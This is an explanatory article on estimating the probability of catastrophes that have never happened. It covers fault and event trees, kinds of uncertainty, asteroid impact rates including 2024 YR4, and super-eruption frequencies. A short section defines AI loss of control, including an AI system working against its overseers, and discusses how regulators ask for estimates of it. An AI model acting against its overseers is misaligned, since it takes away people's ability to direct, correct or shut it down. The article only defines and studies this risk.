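# Estimating the probability of catastrophes that have not happened, from asteroids and reactors to AI loss of control

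## How a probability can be given to something that has never happened

Risk analysis is the study of how likely harmful events are and how much damage they would do. Most of it starts from past cases. A car insurer, for example, sets its prices by the accidents that similar drivers have had. Some of the worst events have no past cases to count, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on searching for asteroids, whether to license a new kind of reactor and whether to let an experiment go ahead. Since the 1940s, physicists, engineers and geologists have developed several ways to estimate the probability of catastrophes that nobody has seen. The evidence behind these estimates ranges from very little to a great deal, and nobody can tell how much there is from the number alone.

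People have long disputed whether such a probability means anything. One school holds that a probability is a frequency, the share of repeated trials that turn out a certain way, and a catastrophe that can happen only once has no repeated trials. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) avoided this problem by keeping the word "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and using "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they considered the right tool when data are scarce. To fix the scale, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower, and the same person can be exactly that confident about a horse race or a meltdown.

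The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people trust a risk estimate more readily when it includes a number, even if the number is a guess. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the coupons show what a probability of 0.632 means but give no reason to assign it to a particular event.

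### Risk, rates and return periods

In Kaplan and Garrick's scheme, a risk analysis consists of the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The result is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. Engineers often reduce the list to a single figure, probability multiplied by consequences, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives before the fuller version. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, because multiplying the two makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to the certain death of one person, and hardly anybody would treat those prospects alike.

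A probability must also refer to a stretch of time. Suppose that a type of reactor has a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation on average. Its annual accident probability is about 1 in 10,000, and its return period, the average time between events of at least a given size, is 10,000 years. If *p* is the annual probability, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over a working life of 40 years, the chance is 0.4% for one reactor and about 80% for at least one accident among 400 such reactors. All three probabilities come from the same accident rate, so people who quote different ones can seem to disagree when they don't.

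A flood with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, but the term is easily misread to mean that one comes every 100 years. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in any given century is about 63%, and a flood in one year does not change the chance of another the next year.

### Three senses of "unprecedented"

Some catastrophes that nobody remembers left evidence in the rocks. No written account of a super-eruption exists, for example, but geologists can date and measure the ash.

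Other catastrophes have never happened with a particular technology but would consist of failures that engineers know well. Before the first meltdown at a commercial nuclear power plant, engineers had no such accidents to count, but they had seen pumps jam, pipes crack and operators misread gauges in other installations for decades. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) recounts that the designers of the first nuclear power plants could also learn from the reactors in the US Navy's early submarines.

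A few feared events have no precedent at all. When physicists considered whether a particle collider might create particles that would destroy the Earth, nobody had observed such particles or such a disaster.

An event can move from one of these groups to another as knowledge grows. Well into the twentieth century, many geologists believed that all the craters on Earth were volcanic, and an asteroid impact would have seemed completely unprecedented to them.

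### Five bases for a number

A long record is the most direct basis for a probability. If geologists find *n* eruptions of a given size in the deposits of the last *T* years, then *n*/*T* is a first estimate of the annual rate. This estimate is unreliable when *n* is small. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an asteroid of a size that strikes with a true probability of 0.004 a year. A century of observation would have a 67% chance of containing no strike, and anyone who estimated the risk from that empty record alone would set it too low.

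A record with no events still limits how high the annual rate is likely to be. If the annual rate is *r*, the chance of seeing nothing in *T* years is about e^(−*rT*), which drops below 5% once *r* exceeds 3/*T*. A hundred years without an event is therefore strong evidence against rates above 3 in 100, but hardly any evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000. The record also cannot include an event that would have left no one to record it. Analysts can learn more from a short record by counting near misses, or by fitting a curve to small events and extending it to large ones, though the extended part of the curve is an assumption.

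Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids will hit the Earth largely without relying on past impacts. They survey the asteroids that cross the Earth's path and use the laws of motion to calculate how often bodies on such orbits will hit. The method needs a nearly complete count of these asteroids and well-tested laws.

Engineers more often break an event into parts with measured failure rates. This lets them estimate the probability of an accident that nobody has seen, provided that each part has failed often enough for its rate to be known and that the analyst has combined the parts correctly.

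Physicists can also derive a limit from theory, by arguing that an event cannot happen, or cannot happen more often than a certain rate, because otherwise the world would look different. The limit may be extremely low, but it is only as reliable as the argument, and the chance that the argument contains a mistake can be much larger than the limit.

The remaining basis for a probability is expert judgement. Analysts have methods for collecting opinions and for weighting experts by past accuracy, but Paté-Cornell advises them to use experts only for the parts of a problem where they have real experience. In practice, analysts often rely on opinion more loosely. In a survey first published in 2020, Beard and colleagues examined 66 sources with estimates for the gravest hazards to humanity. In 45% of them, including every source on artificial intelligence, the number came at least partly from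 somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

Most estimates mix these bases. A reactor study may take pump failures from maintenance logs, the behaviour of overheated fuel from physics and the odds of an operator's mistake from a panel of experts. What counts as a basis is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: from past observations of similar events, by deduction from a reliable model, or from the forecaster's own judgement. They accept that asteroid estimates combine observation with deduction, but treat this as an exception that depends on the system being purely physical. A breakdown into parts is a similar combination that uses past observations of the parts instead of the catastrophe, and it has worked on systems with human operators.

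### An event tree and a fault tree

When engineers calculate an accident's probability from the probabilities of the events that could lead to it, they mainly use two diagrams, the event tree and the fault tree. An event tree starts from a triggering event and branches at each later success or failure, with a probability on every branch. A fault tree works back from a system failure to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. Analysts commonly use them together, with the event tree setting out the possible sequences and fault trees giving the probability that each safety system in a sequence fails (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

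A hypothetical nuclear plant needs electricity to keep its fuel cool. The outside grid fails once in ten years. The plant has two backup generators, and if neither starts, the crew has a 9 in 10 chance of restoring power before the batteries run down.

The fault tree gives the probability that backup power fails. Each of the two generators fails to start 1 time in 50, so both fail by coincidence with probability 1/50 × 1/50, or 0.0004. They also share a fuel tank, and with probability 0.001 the fuel is bad and stops both. Either event is enough to cut backup power, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets about 0.0014. The event tree then has three possible outcomes.

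| After the grid fails | Calculation | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Backup starts | 0.1 × 0.9986 | 0.09986 |
| Backup fails, crew restores power in time | 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.9 | 0.000126 |
| Backup fails, crew is too late | 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.1 | 0.000014 |

The accident has a return period of about 71,000 years. An analyst who overlooked the shared tank would have calculated 250,000 years. Bad fuel is a common-cause failure, a single cause that disables several safeguards at once. Because of such failures, the failure rates of safeguards can't simply be multiplied together. The correct rule, which Paté-Cornell calls essential to all such computations, is p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). Once one generator has failed, the chance that the other fails too rises from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 15.

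The middle row of the table makes the estimate testable. Across 400 such plants, the crews should face a close call about once in 20 years. If close calls come every two years, something in the tree is wrong, and engineers can discover the error without waiting for a meltdown.

Analysts cannot learn as easily about an accident sequence they left out of their analysis. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of reactor accidents, complained that the list of possible accidents is endless and that the ones to worry about are those the analysts missed. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed an extra category, "other", with its own probability. The fact that nothing in this category has happened yet is evidence about that probability, but it is weak evidence for a young technology. For example, 2,000 reactor-years without such an accident are still compatible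 with a rate as high as about 1 in 700 per reactor-year.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Before someone throws a fair die, the chance of a six is 1 in 6, and for practical purposes no amount of research will improve on that estimate. If the die has already landed under a cup, the chance is still 1 in 6 for everyone at the table, but the result is now fixed and they could learn it by lifting the cup.

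Uncertainty about the coming throw is aleatory because it comes from variation that would remain even if the analyst had fully described the process at the chosen level of detail. Uncertainty about the die under the cup is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, which evidence could reduce. The classification depends on the level of detail, since a physicist with a fast enough camera might predict some throws. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, therefore leave it to the person who builds the model. Uncertainty is epistemic if that person sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise.

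Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from limited knowledge usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. Gusts vary by chance, and engineers know the pattern of variation only from a limited run of measurements.

A single number that combines the frequency of accidents with uncertainty about that frequency can mislead. Suppose experts are evenly split over whether a reactor design has an accident once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000. The average of the two rates, about one in 2,000 years, is a fair summary for one reactor in one year. For 400 reactors, it suggests an accident every five years, but half the experts expect one every two and a half years and the other half expect one every 250. Good and bad luck tend to average out across plants, but a mistake about the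 design applies to all 400. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to report a range of possible frequencies with a probability for each, never just one frequency.

### Four questions, and the case of AI

Four questions help to tell a well-founded estimate from a guess. The first is what steps produce the event. An analyst who cannot describe them has only a record or an opinion to go on. The second is where the input numbers come from. If they are invented, as in the tree above, so is the answer, however careful the tree. The third is what could have shown the estimate wrong. The best estimates imply something about smaller or more frequent events that people can check. The fourth is how the estimate fared when checked. This takes time to judge, because a single accident does not refute a figure of 1 in 10,000 and a few decades without one do not confirm it.

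The same questions now apply to artificial intelligence. AI loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system whose actions cause serious harm. It can happen because a system works against its overseers, or because people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back.

The probability of loss of control depends on how the term is defined, and definitions vary. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers developers of general-purpose AI models, uses nearly the same three verbs but does not require the loss to be permanent. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities with contributions from more than 100 participants, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues,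 2025) found the same disagreement across the wider literature and proposed degrees of loss of control instead. Loss of control under the broad definition is at least as probable as under the narrow one, so two forecasters may give different probabilities only because they have different events in mind.

Regulators have nevertheless begun to ask for estimates. Developers who sign the European code undertake to estimate the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, although they may use a word such as "unlikely" instead of a figure. The Singapore document describes the assessment of this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It also notes that few people apply to AI the structured techniques that nuclear and aviation engineers use for accidents that have not yet occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such techniques can work for AI, because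 there is no class of similar past events and no theory from which to deduce the odds. Reactor engineers also had to begin without a record of the accident they feared. The methods that they and others used instead, and how well those methods worked, are the best available evidence on whether the doubt is justified.

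## Asteroid impacts

Nobody has seen an asteroid a kilometre wide hit the Earth, but astronomers know how often it happens to within a factor of about two. They estimate the rate by multiplying the number of asteroids of that size that travel near the Earth by the probability that an average one hits it in a given year. Astronomers can count the asteroids before they hit, whereas geologists estimating the rate of super-eruptions have to count the deposits of past ones.

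### Counting the asteroids

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. According to *Impact lethality and risks in today's world* (Chapman, 2002), astronomers found in 1932 the first asteroid known to cross the Earth's path, and in the early 1970s they knew of fewer than 20 near-Earth asteroids. By January 2025 they had catalogued more than 11,000 that are probably wider than 140 metres.

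The catalogue is incomplete because telescopes miss asteroids that are small, dark or badly placed in the sky. To correct for this, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, started from about 15,000 asteroids that the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona detected between 2013 and 2022. They sorted possible asteroids into groups by orbit and brightness and placed many imaginary ones in each group. Then they calculated how many of these the survey would have detected, given where its telescopes pointed and how faint an object they could see. If the survey would detect one in five asteroids in a group and it found 20, the group contains about 100. Many groups have too few detections for this correction alone, so the model also uses simulations of how asteroids drift inwards from the main belt between Mars and Jupiter.

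Brightness is an imperfect guide to size, since a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. To convert brightness to size, Nesvorný and colleagues used the typical mix of dark and pale surfaces among 428 asteroids that NASA's infrared telescope WISE had measured. They estimated that there are 830 near-Earth objects wider than 1 km, give or take 60, and about 20,000 wider than 140 metres.

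*The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) presents a newer model based on a different set of telescopes. It puts the number of objects above a certain brightness at 964, with an error of about 30, and estimates that astronomers have already found 88% of them. An asteroid of that brightness is about 1 km wide if its surface reflects a typical share of sunlight, so the two models do not count quite the same set of objects. Between October 2022 and March 2023, revisions to brightness values in the official catalogue also removed 49 known asteroids from this class. A round figure of 1,000 is therefore a little high but reasonable.

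### From a count to a rate

The gravity of the planets slowly turns and reshapes the orbits of near-Earth asteroids. Over long periods, it is largely chance whether an asteroid crosses the Earth's path when the Earth is there. Astronomers can therefore simulate many asteroids and calculate an asteroid's average probability of hitting the Earth. In the model of Nesvorný and colleagues, this probability is about 1.5 in a billion per year for asteroids several kilometres wide and 2.1 in a billion for those a few hundred metres wide.

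If 1,000 objects each have a 2-in-a-billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, the expected number of impacts is 1,000 × 0.000000002 = 0.000002 per year, or one every 500,000 years on average. Nesvorný and colleagues use a lower count and a separate impact probability for each size, and get one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years.

Other calculations of the collision probability give similar answers. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) followed 5 million simulated asteroids wider than about 140 metres for 150 years each. Three hit the Earth, a rate of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year, though one hit more or fewer would have changed the result by a third. The paper compares this with a 2002 calculation, based on 244 real asteroids, that gave 1.68 in a billion. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the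 Moon. I* (2026) compared two ways of counting impacts in a simulation of near-Earth objects. Counting the hits on the Earth directly gave 5, and adding up the impact probabilities of all the close passes gave an expected 5.5.

The Moon's craters provide a check on estimated impact rates that doesn't require a telescope survey. The Moon is in the same part of space as the Earth but has no rain or moving continents to erase its craters, and scientists can date some of its surfaces from rock samples. Nesvorný and colleagues converted their impact rate into a rate of lunar craters, assuming that the Earth takes 20 hits for each one on the Moon and that a 1 km asteroid makes a crater about 20 km across. Their prediction fell roughly between the two standard crater counts. The check is weakest for large craters, because the young lunar plains have so few that scientists must count them on ancient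 ground, which may have been hit by a different population of asteroids. Even so, Chapman concluded from the cratered surfaces that impact rates have varied by no more than a factor of a few in the past 3.5 billion years, apart from brief showers.

Another reason for confidence is that recent estimates of the impact rate are close to an early one based on much less evidence. In 1958, when astronomers knew of only a handful of these objects, Ernst Öpik estimated that those wider than 130 metres hit Earth at a rate of 4.6 in 100,000 per year. Two of the most recent estimates that Nugent and colleagues collected, for objects wider than 140 metres, are 4 in 100,000 per year, although some made in the intervening years were up to ten times higher. Nugent and colleagues infer that the undiscovered asteroids probably move on the same kinds of orbit as the discovered ones.

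The method does worse for small objects. Nesvorný and colleagues calculate that an asteroid wider than 10 metres should arrive about every 40 years, but observers of fireballs in the atmosphere have estimated one every 10 years. To explain the discrepancy, Nesvorný and colleagues suggest that small asteroids may be darker, and so larger for their brightness, than the model assumes. Researchers could detect this error because small impacts are common enough to count, and it is a warning against extending a model far beyond the sizes it was built on.

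### How large an impact would be a global catastrophe

The rate of impacts alone does not determine how many people would die. At a NASA workshop in 1981, some participants put the chance that an impact would destroy civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 per year. Chapman and Morrison recount in *Risk to Civilization* that this figure was extremely uncertain and that the true value could conceivably have been anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 10 million.

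The same two planetary scientists published a fuller analysis in *Nature* in 1994. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, describes it as the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment for asteroids and comets. The two scientists estimated that an object wider than about 1.5 km would cause a global catastrophe and kill at least a quarter of humanity. Averaged over very long periods, impacts would kill about 3,000 people a year.

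In a companion chapter in *The Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Chapman and the psychologist Slovic (1993) explain the reasoning. A large impact throws fine dust into the stratosphere, and if the dust cools the surface by a few degrees for many months, harvests fail around the world. Few countries store enough food for a year. Atmospheric scientists had calculated that an impact with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT would have effects like those of a large volcanic eruption, with crop losses in at least one region. At a million megatons, less than 1% of sunlight would get through the dust. Morrison and colleagues placed the threshold between these two energies, at 500,000 megatons, and used the impact curve to estimate that such an event happens about once in 500,000 years.

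They assumed 1.5 billion deaths, a little over a quarter of the world's population at the time, because they had defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a quarter of the world's people. They did not calculate how many people would starve. Two such events per million years give the 3,000 deaths a year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 2 million for each person. Including the risk from large tsunamis, they put the lifetime odds of dying from an impact at about 1 in 20,000. Newspapers repeated the comparison with everyday dangers, and Ball told British readers in *Beware bolts from the blue* that an impact was as likely to kill them as a plane crash.

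In this estimate, the impact rate was far less uncertain than the threshold energy. Morrison and colleagues thought that the threshold could be ten times lower or higher, which corresponds to a stony asteroid between just under 1 km and just under 4 km wide. Across that range, the lifetime odds run from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. By contrast, the astronomers' well-publicised dispute around 2000 was over whether there were 700 or 1,200 asteroids wider than 1 km.

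There may be no single threshold. Boslough points out that the same asteroid could start vast fires if it hit one place but have little global effect if it fell into a deep ocean. How societies would cope is even harder to predict. Chapman (2004) complained in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* that scientists had written many papers on the number of large asteroids, while almost nobody had funded serious research on the psychology, sociology and economics of such a disaster, which he considered the largest sources of uncertainty. By then a NASA team had lowered the long-run average to about 1,100 deaths a year, with a range from 363 to 3,209, partly because it counted fewer large asteroids and partly because it assumed a higher threshold.

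### The probability that a known asteroid will hit

A probability for one particular asteroid is a different kind of number. Each measurement of an asteroid's position in the sky has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the same observations. The impact probability is the share of those orbits that end in a collision, with better-fitting orbits counting for more. Six numbers define an orbit. If **x** stands for the six, *q*(**x**) for how probable each combination is given the observations, and *F* for the set of orbits that hit, then the probability is

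P = ∫_F *q*(**x**) d**x**.

*A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (2021) gives this definition for Sentry-II, a system that searches for possible impacts, typically over the next 100 years. Astronomers can approximate the integral by sampling many possible orbits and following each one forward. In *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025), for example, 410 of about 10,000 sampled orbits for the asteroid 2024 YR4 led to a collision with the Moon, which gave a probability of 4.1%.

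When observations are very few, the calculated impact probability depends heavily on which orbits the analyst considered plausible beforehand. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) reconstructed the case of 2008 TC3, a small asteroid that hit the Earth. After 43 minutes of observations, the calculated probability ranged from 0.4% to 67%, depending on the starting assumptions and the assumed size of the measurement errors. After 99 minutes, it was at least 96% under every set of assumptions.

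### 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, in December 2024. Some of the orbits that fitted the first observations hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for the asteroid in old images, reports that the probability of impact passed 1% by 27 January 2025 and peaked at 3.1%. Observatories around the world kept measuring the asteroid's position, and within weeks the probability fell to almost zero. By spring the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground, and the probability that it would hit the Moon stood at 4.3%.

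Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for a better prediction of whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032. Then a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to see the asteroid against stars with precisely known positions. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three groups within the team analysed the images separately and got consistent positions. The new data made the prediction for 2032 about 32 times more precise. The asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the centre of the Moon, give or take 800 km.

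The published figures are detailed enough to reproduce the calculation. Before February 2026, the prediction of where the asteroid would cross a line drawn near the Earth had a standard error of 23,000 km. The crossing points that would lead to a lunar impact covered a 2,630 km stretch of that line, starting 8,500 km from the best estimate. A normal distribution with that standard error has 4.2% of its probability in the stretch, close to the published 4.3%. Afterwards, the standard error was 720 km and the nearest impact point was about 20,000 km, or 28 standard errors, from the best estimate.

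### Why the probability rises before it falls

An asteroid's estimated impact probability often rises as observations come in and then drops to zero, a pattern that *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) describes as typical. New observations narrow the range of possible paths, so the Earth or the Moon takes up a growing share of that range as long as it remains inside. The probability drops once the range no longer includes the target.

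The table shows the effect using the lunar figures for 2024 YR4. Every row has the same best estimate, from early 2026, and only the standard error changes. The first row is the real case and the others are hypothetical.

| Standard error of the prediction | Probability of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 11,500 km | 6.3% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

With measurements twice as good, astronomers would have announced a higher risk from an asteroid that was going to miss.

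The same thing happened with Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide. In December 2004, astronomers first gave it a 0.02% chance of hitting the Earth on 13 April 2029. By 27 December the estimate had risen to 2.7%, according to *NEOviz* (2024), before further data ruled that impact out. A rising probability should still be taken seriously, even though such scares usually end well. If the calculations are right, about 3 in 100 asteroids that reach 3% will hit, and for those the probability will keep rising to 100%.

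Apophis and 2024 YR4 had about a 94% chance of both missing if their peak impact probabilities were correct, so the two misses cannot show whether the calculations are right. Actual impacts are a better test of the underlying orbital mechanics. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. III* (2026) compared calculated and observed impacts for twelve small asteroids that hit the Earth and found generally good agreement. One of them, less than a metre wide, entered the atmosphere over the Arafura Sea on 15 May 2026 within about 10 minutes of the calculated time. These calculations covered only 17 hours on average. 2024 YR4 allowed a check over a longer period, because Webb found it again after eight months, half a standard error from its predicted position.

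The asteroid's orbit had not changed. NASA explained that the new result came from better knowledge of where the asteroid would be in 2032. The uncertainty was epistemic, like the uncertainty about the die under the cup, and the telescope's observations resolved it. The 4.3% chance of a lunar impact described what astronomers knew in 2025, while Boslough argues that the asteroid's own probability of impact is always either zero or one. The 4.3% was still the right figure for deciding whether to use Webb's time for another look.

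### What a survey removes and what it leaves

Finding asteroids one by one reduces the overall risk in the same way. Astronomers treat an undiscovered asteroid's path as random and assign it the average collision probability. Once they have found it and calculated that it will miss, they can stop counting it towards the risk. In 1998, NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km. None of those found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. If 12% of about 960 remain undiscovered, as the ATLAS model suggests, the annual probability of an impact from this group falls from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 4 million.

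Boslough compares an asteroid survey to looking both ways before crossing a road, which doesn't change the traffic but lets a pedestrian wait. If astronomers found an asteroid on a collision course, the assessed risk would jump, but a spacecraft might be able to deflect the asteroid. A survey that finds none is reassuring for only about a century, because astronomers usually don't calculate orbits further ahead. Over millions of years, the planets' gravity will send some of today's harmless asteroids into the Earth, so the long-run rate of one impact in roughly half a million years still holds for that timescale.

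Chapman's 2004 review put the expected toll from asteroid impacts at about 1,090 deaths a year before any survey. With 90% of the large asteroids found and ruled out as threats, it would fall to about 155. Of these, 88 would come from the few large asteroids not yet found, and most of the rest from smaller objects that hit land. The lower estimate still had a wide range, from 36 to 813 deaths a year, because telescopes cannot reduce the uncertainty about what an impact would do.

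Most smaller asteroids are still undiscovered. The US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but only about 36% have been found according to the ATLAS model, and other estimates reach 55%. An asteroid of this size hits Earth about every 20,000 years and could devastate a region. NASA's planned space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should help. In simulations reported in *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024), the telescope found more than 90% of asteroids a few hundred metres wide within five years, but only a small share of those 50 metres wide.

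An object about 50 metres across probably caused the explosion over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908, which flattened thousands of square kilometres of forest. Estimates of asteroid numbers are least certain at roughly this size, because these asteroids hit too rarely for anyone to count the impacts and are too faint for telescopes to find easily. Chapman put the uncertainty at close to a factor of ten. He also found it odd that an explosion expected less than once in 1,000 years had happened so recently, and suggested that a smaller, more common object might have been responsible. For the smallest objects, *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) infers the population from the orbits of bodies that burned up as fireballs.

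Comets leave another gap because some take so long to orbit the Sun that no modern telescope has had a chance to see them. Astronomers might discover one on a collision course only months before it arrived. Morrison and colleagues wrote in 1993 that long-period comets might hit Earth up to a quarter as often as asteroids of the same energy. A decade later, Chapman reported an estimate that comets made up about 1% of the risk from impacts, but comets' share of the remaining risk grows as astronomers rule out more large asteroids as threats.

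The standard estimates assume that the population of near-Earth objects is in a steady state, with new asteroids from the main belt replacing those that are lost. Napier (2015) disputes this assumption, arguing that giant comets occasionally break up in the inner solar system and cause bombardments that last up to 100,000 years. Chapman replies that such showers have added a negligible share of the Moon's craters. This makes it unlikely that they dominate the long-run average impact rate, but an average over 3.5 billion years cannot rule out a higher rate in any particular 100,000 years.

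## Super-eruptions

A super-eruption is a volcanic eruption that throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material. The most recent happened 27,000 years ago at Taupo in New Zealand, according to *Questions About Supervolcanoes*, a page by the US Geological Survey (USGS). Another would drop ash over a whole region and disturb the global climate for years or decades.

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimated that super-eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, roughly 30 times as often as impacts by asteroids a kilometre wide. They got this rate mainly by counting old deposits, using a statistical model to allow for those nobody has found, whereas astronomers derived the asteroid rate largely from physics.

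### Counting old eruptions

Rougier and colleagues measured the size of an eruption by the mass *m* of what it threw out, in kilograms:

M = log₁₀(*m*) − 7.

Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much erupted material. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines had a magnitude of 6.1, and the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia reached 7.0. Super-eruptions are those of magnitude 8 or more. The largest known eruption of the past 100,000 years, at Toba in Indonesia, had a magnitude of 9.1.

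The data came from LaMEVE, an international database that lists 1,379 eruptions from that period. Geologists estimate the size of most old eruptions from the extent and thickness of the deposits. Even for a well-mapped ash layer, the uncertainty is usually more than 0.3 in magnitude, or a factor of two in mass. It can also be hard to tell whether a deposit came from one eruption or several. USGS's *Crystal clues* explains, for example, that Yellowstone's last giant eruption now looks more complex than geologists had thought. Splitting such a deposit into several eruptions would raise the count and lower the sizes.

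Measurement errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but rounding can bias the whole estimate. Many eruptions in the database have whole-number magnitudes because of how they were recorded. For 163 of them, the compilers had only a score on an older scale, the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs in whole numbers from 0 to 8. They entered a VEI of 6 as magnitude 6.0, although the true magnitude could have been anything up to 6.9. Rougier and colleagues suspected that volcanologists had rounded many of the other magnitudes to the nearest whole number, so they grouped eruptions into ranges centred on whole numbers, such as 6.5 to 7.5. An eruption rounded from 6.8 to 7 would then stay in the right group.

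Where the groups begin has a large effect on the estimate. Another team used the same database but began its groups at whole-number magnitudes. Small eruptions are more common than large ones, so rounding moved more eruptions up into each group than out of it, which made large eruptions seem more frequent than they were. Rougier and colleagues think this helps explain why the other team estimated a return period of 420 years for magnitude 7, while they estimated 1,200 years.

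Missing records are a bigger problem. An old eruption enters the database only if its deposit has survived and a geologist has found it, dated it and estimated its size. Erosion removes some deposits, and younger rock covers others. Also, nobody could record an eruption that left no survivors. If eruptions came at a steady rate and geologists had found them all, a graph of the running total against time would be roughly a straight line. The actual graphs are nearly flat in the distant past and steepen towards the present.

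For each size below magnitude 7.5, Rougier and colleagues judged by eye when the line became straight and discarded older eruptions. Most of the eruptions they kept were from the past 2,000 years. The largest eruptions are too rare for this method, so for those they used the full 100,000 years and allowed for gaps in the record.

### From a count to a rate

The statistical model treats eruptions as a Poisson process, in which the chance of an eruption is the same every year, however long ago the last one was. For each size group, the simplest estimate of the annual rate is again the count divided by the years of complete record. On a logarithmic graph, the rates for most groups lie close to a smooth, almost straight line. The rate for the group from 7.5 to 8.5 is well below that line, since the database has four such eruptions and about twelve would fit the trend.

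Rougier and colleagues concluded that geologists have yet to identify roughly eight eruptions of this size, or fewer if they have underestimated the size of some they already know about. For example, the estimated magnitude of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini in Greece rose from 7.1 to 7.3 when researchers added the material that had fallen back inside the crater. The model therefore allowed for up to two eruptions being in the wrong group and treated the recorded number of large eruptions as a minimum.

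The team then fitted a smooth curve to all the groups together. If *λ* is the annual rate of eruptions of magnitude 4.5 or more and *F*(*m*) is the share of these that are smaller than *m*, the rate of eruptions of at least magnitude *m* is

*λ*(*m*) = *λ* × [1 − *F*(*m*)].

The estimate of *λ* was 0.22 eruptions per year, or about one every five years. The estimated return period for magnitude 8 was 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. The probability of at least one super-eruption in a century is therefore 1 − e^(−100/17,000), or about 0.6%, with an interval of 0.2% to 1.9%.

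This result relies on hardly any physics. Rougier and colleagues chose the type of curve because it fitted the data and made the calculations easy. They set a maximum magnitude of 9.3, based largely on the biggest known deposits, but changing it made no visible difference below magnitude 8.5. They also explained that a good theory of one volcano would not determine the global curve, because the curve combines many volcanoes that behave differently, and a peculiarity of one kind tends to disappear when they are combined.

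### How many eruptions are missing?

In 2004, Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer estimated the return period of super-eruptions at between 45,000 and 714,000 years, using 42 eruptions from the past 36 million years. A longer record contains more super-eruptions, but erosion, burial and the crushing of rock in mountain belts have probably destroyed or hidden the evidence of a large share of them, and every missing eruption makes the return period look longer. The rate may also have changed over that time, since the record includes two periods of unusually intense volcanism. Mason and colleagues counted only super-eruptions, so they had no data on smaller eruptions to show that the count might be too low.

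Whether the record is missing large eruptions is still open to dispute. Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, warned that random sequences naturally contain long pauses, which researchers can mistake for gaps in the record. Papale did not correct for missing eruptions, and the published daily rate for VEI 8 equals one eruption every 78,000 years.

However, chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall that Rougier and colleagues found. If the average is twelve eruptions per 100,000 years, the probability of four or fewer is less than 1%. Either geologists have missed some eruptions or the trend from smaller eruptions does not continue to the largest.

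Large eruptions can also be counted from ice cores, without finding ash on land. These eruptions put sulfur into the stratosphere, and some of it settles on Antarctica as sulfate. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, measured the sulfate along an ice core from Dome C. They subtracted the background, which comes mostly from marine life, and added up the sulfate in each peak. They found 678 peaks above 20 milligrams per square metre and 28 equally large dips below the background, so random noise could account for only about 4% of the peaks.

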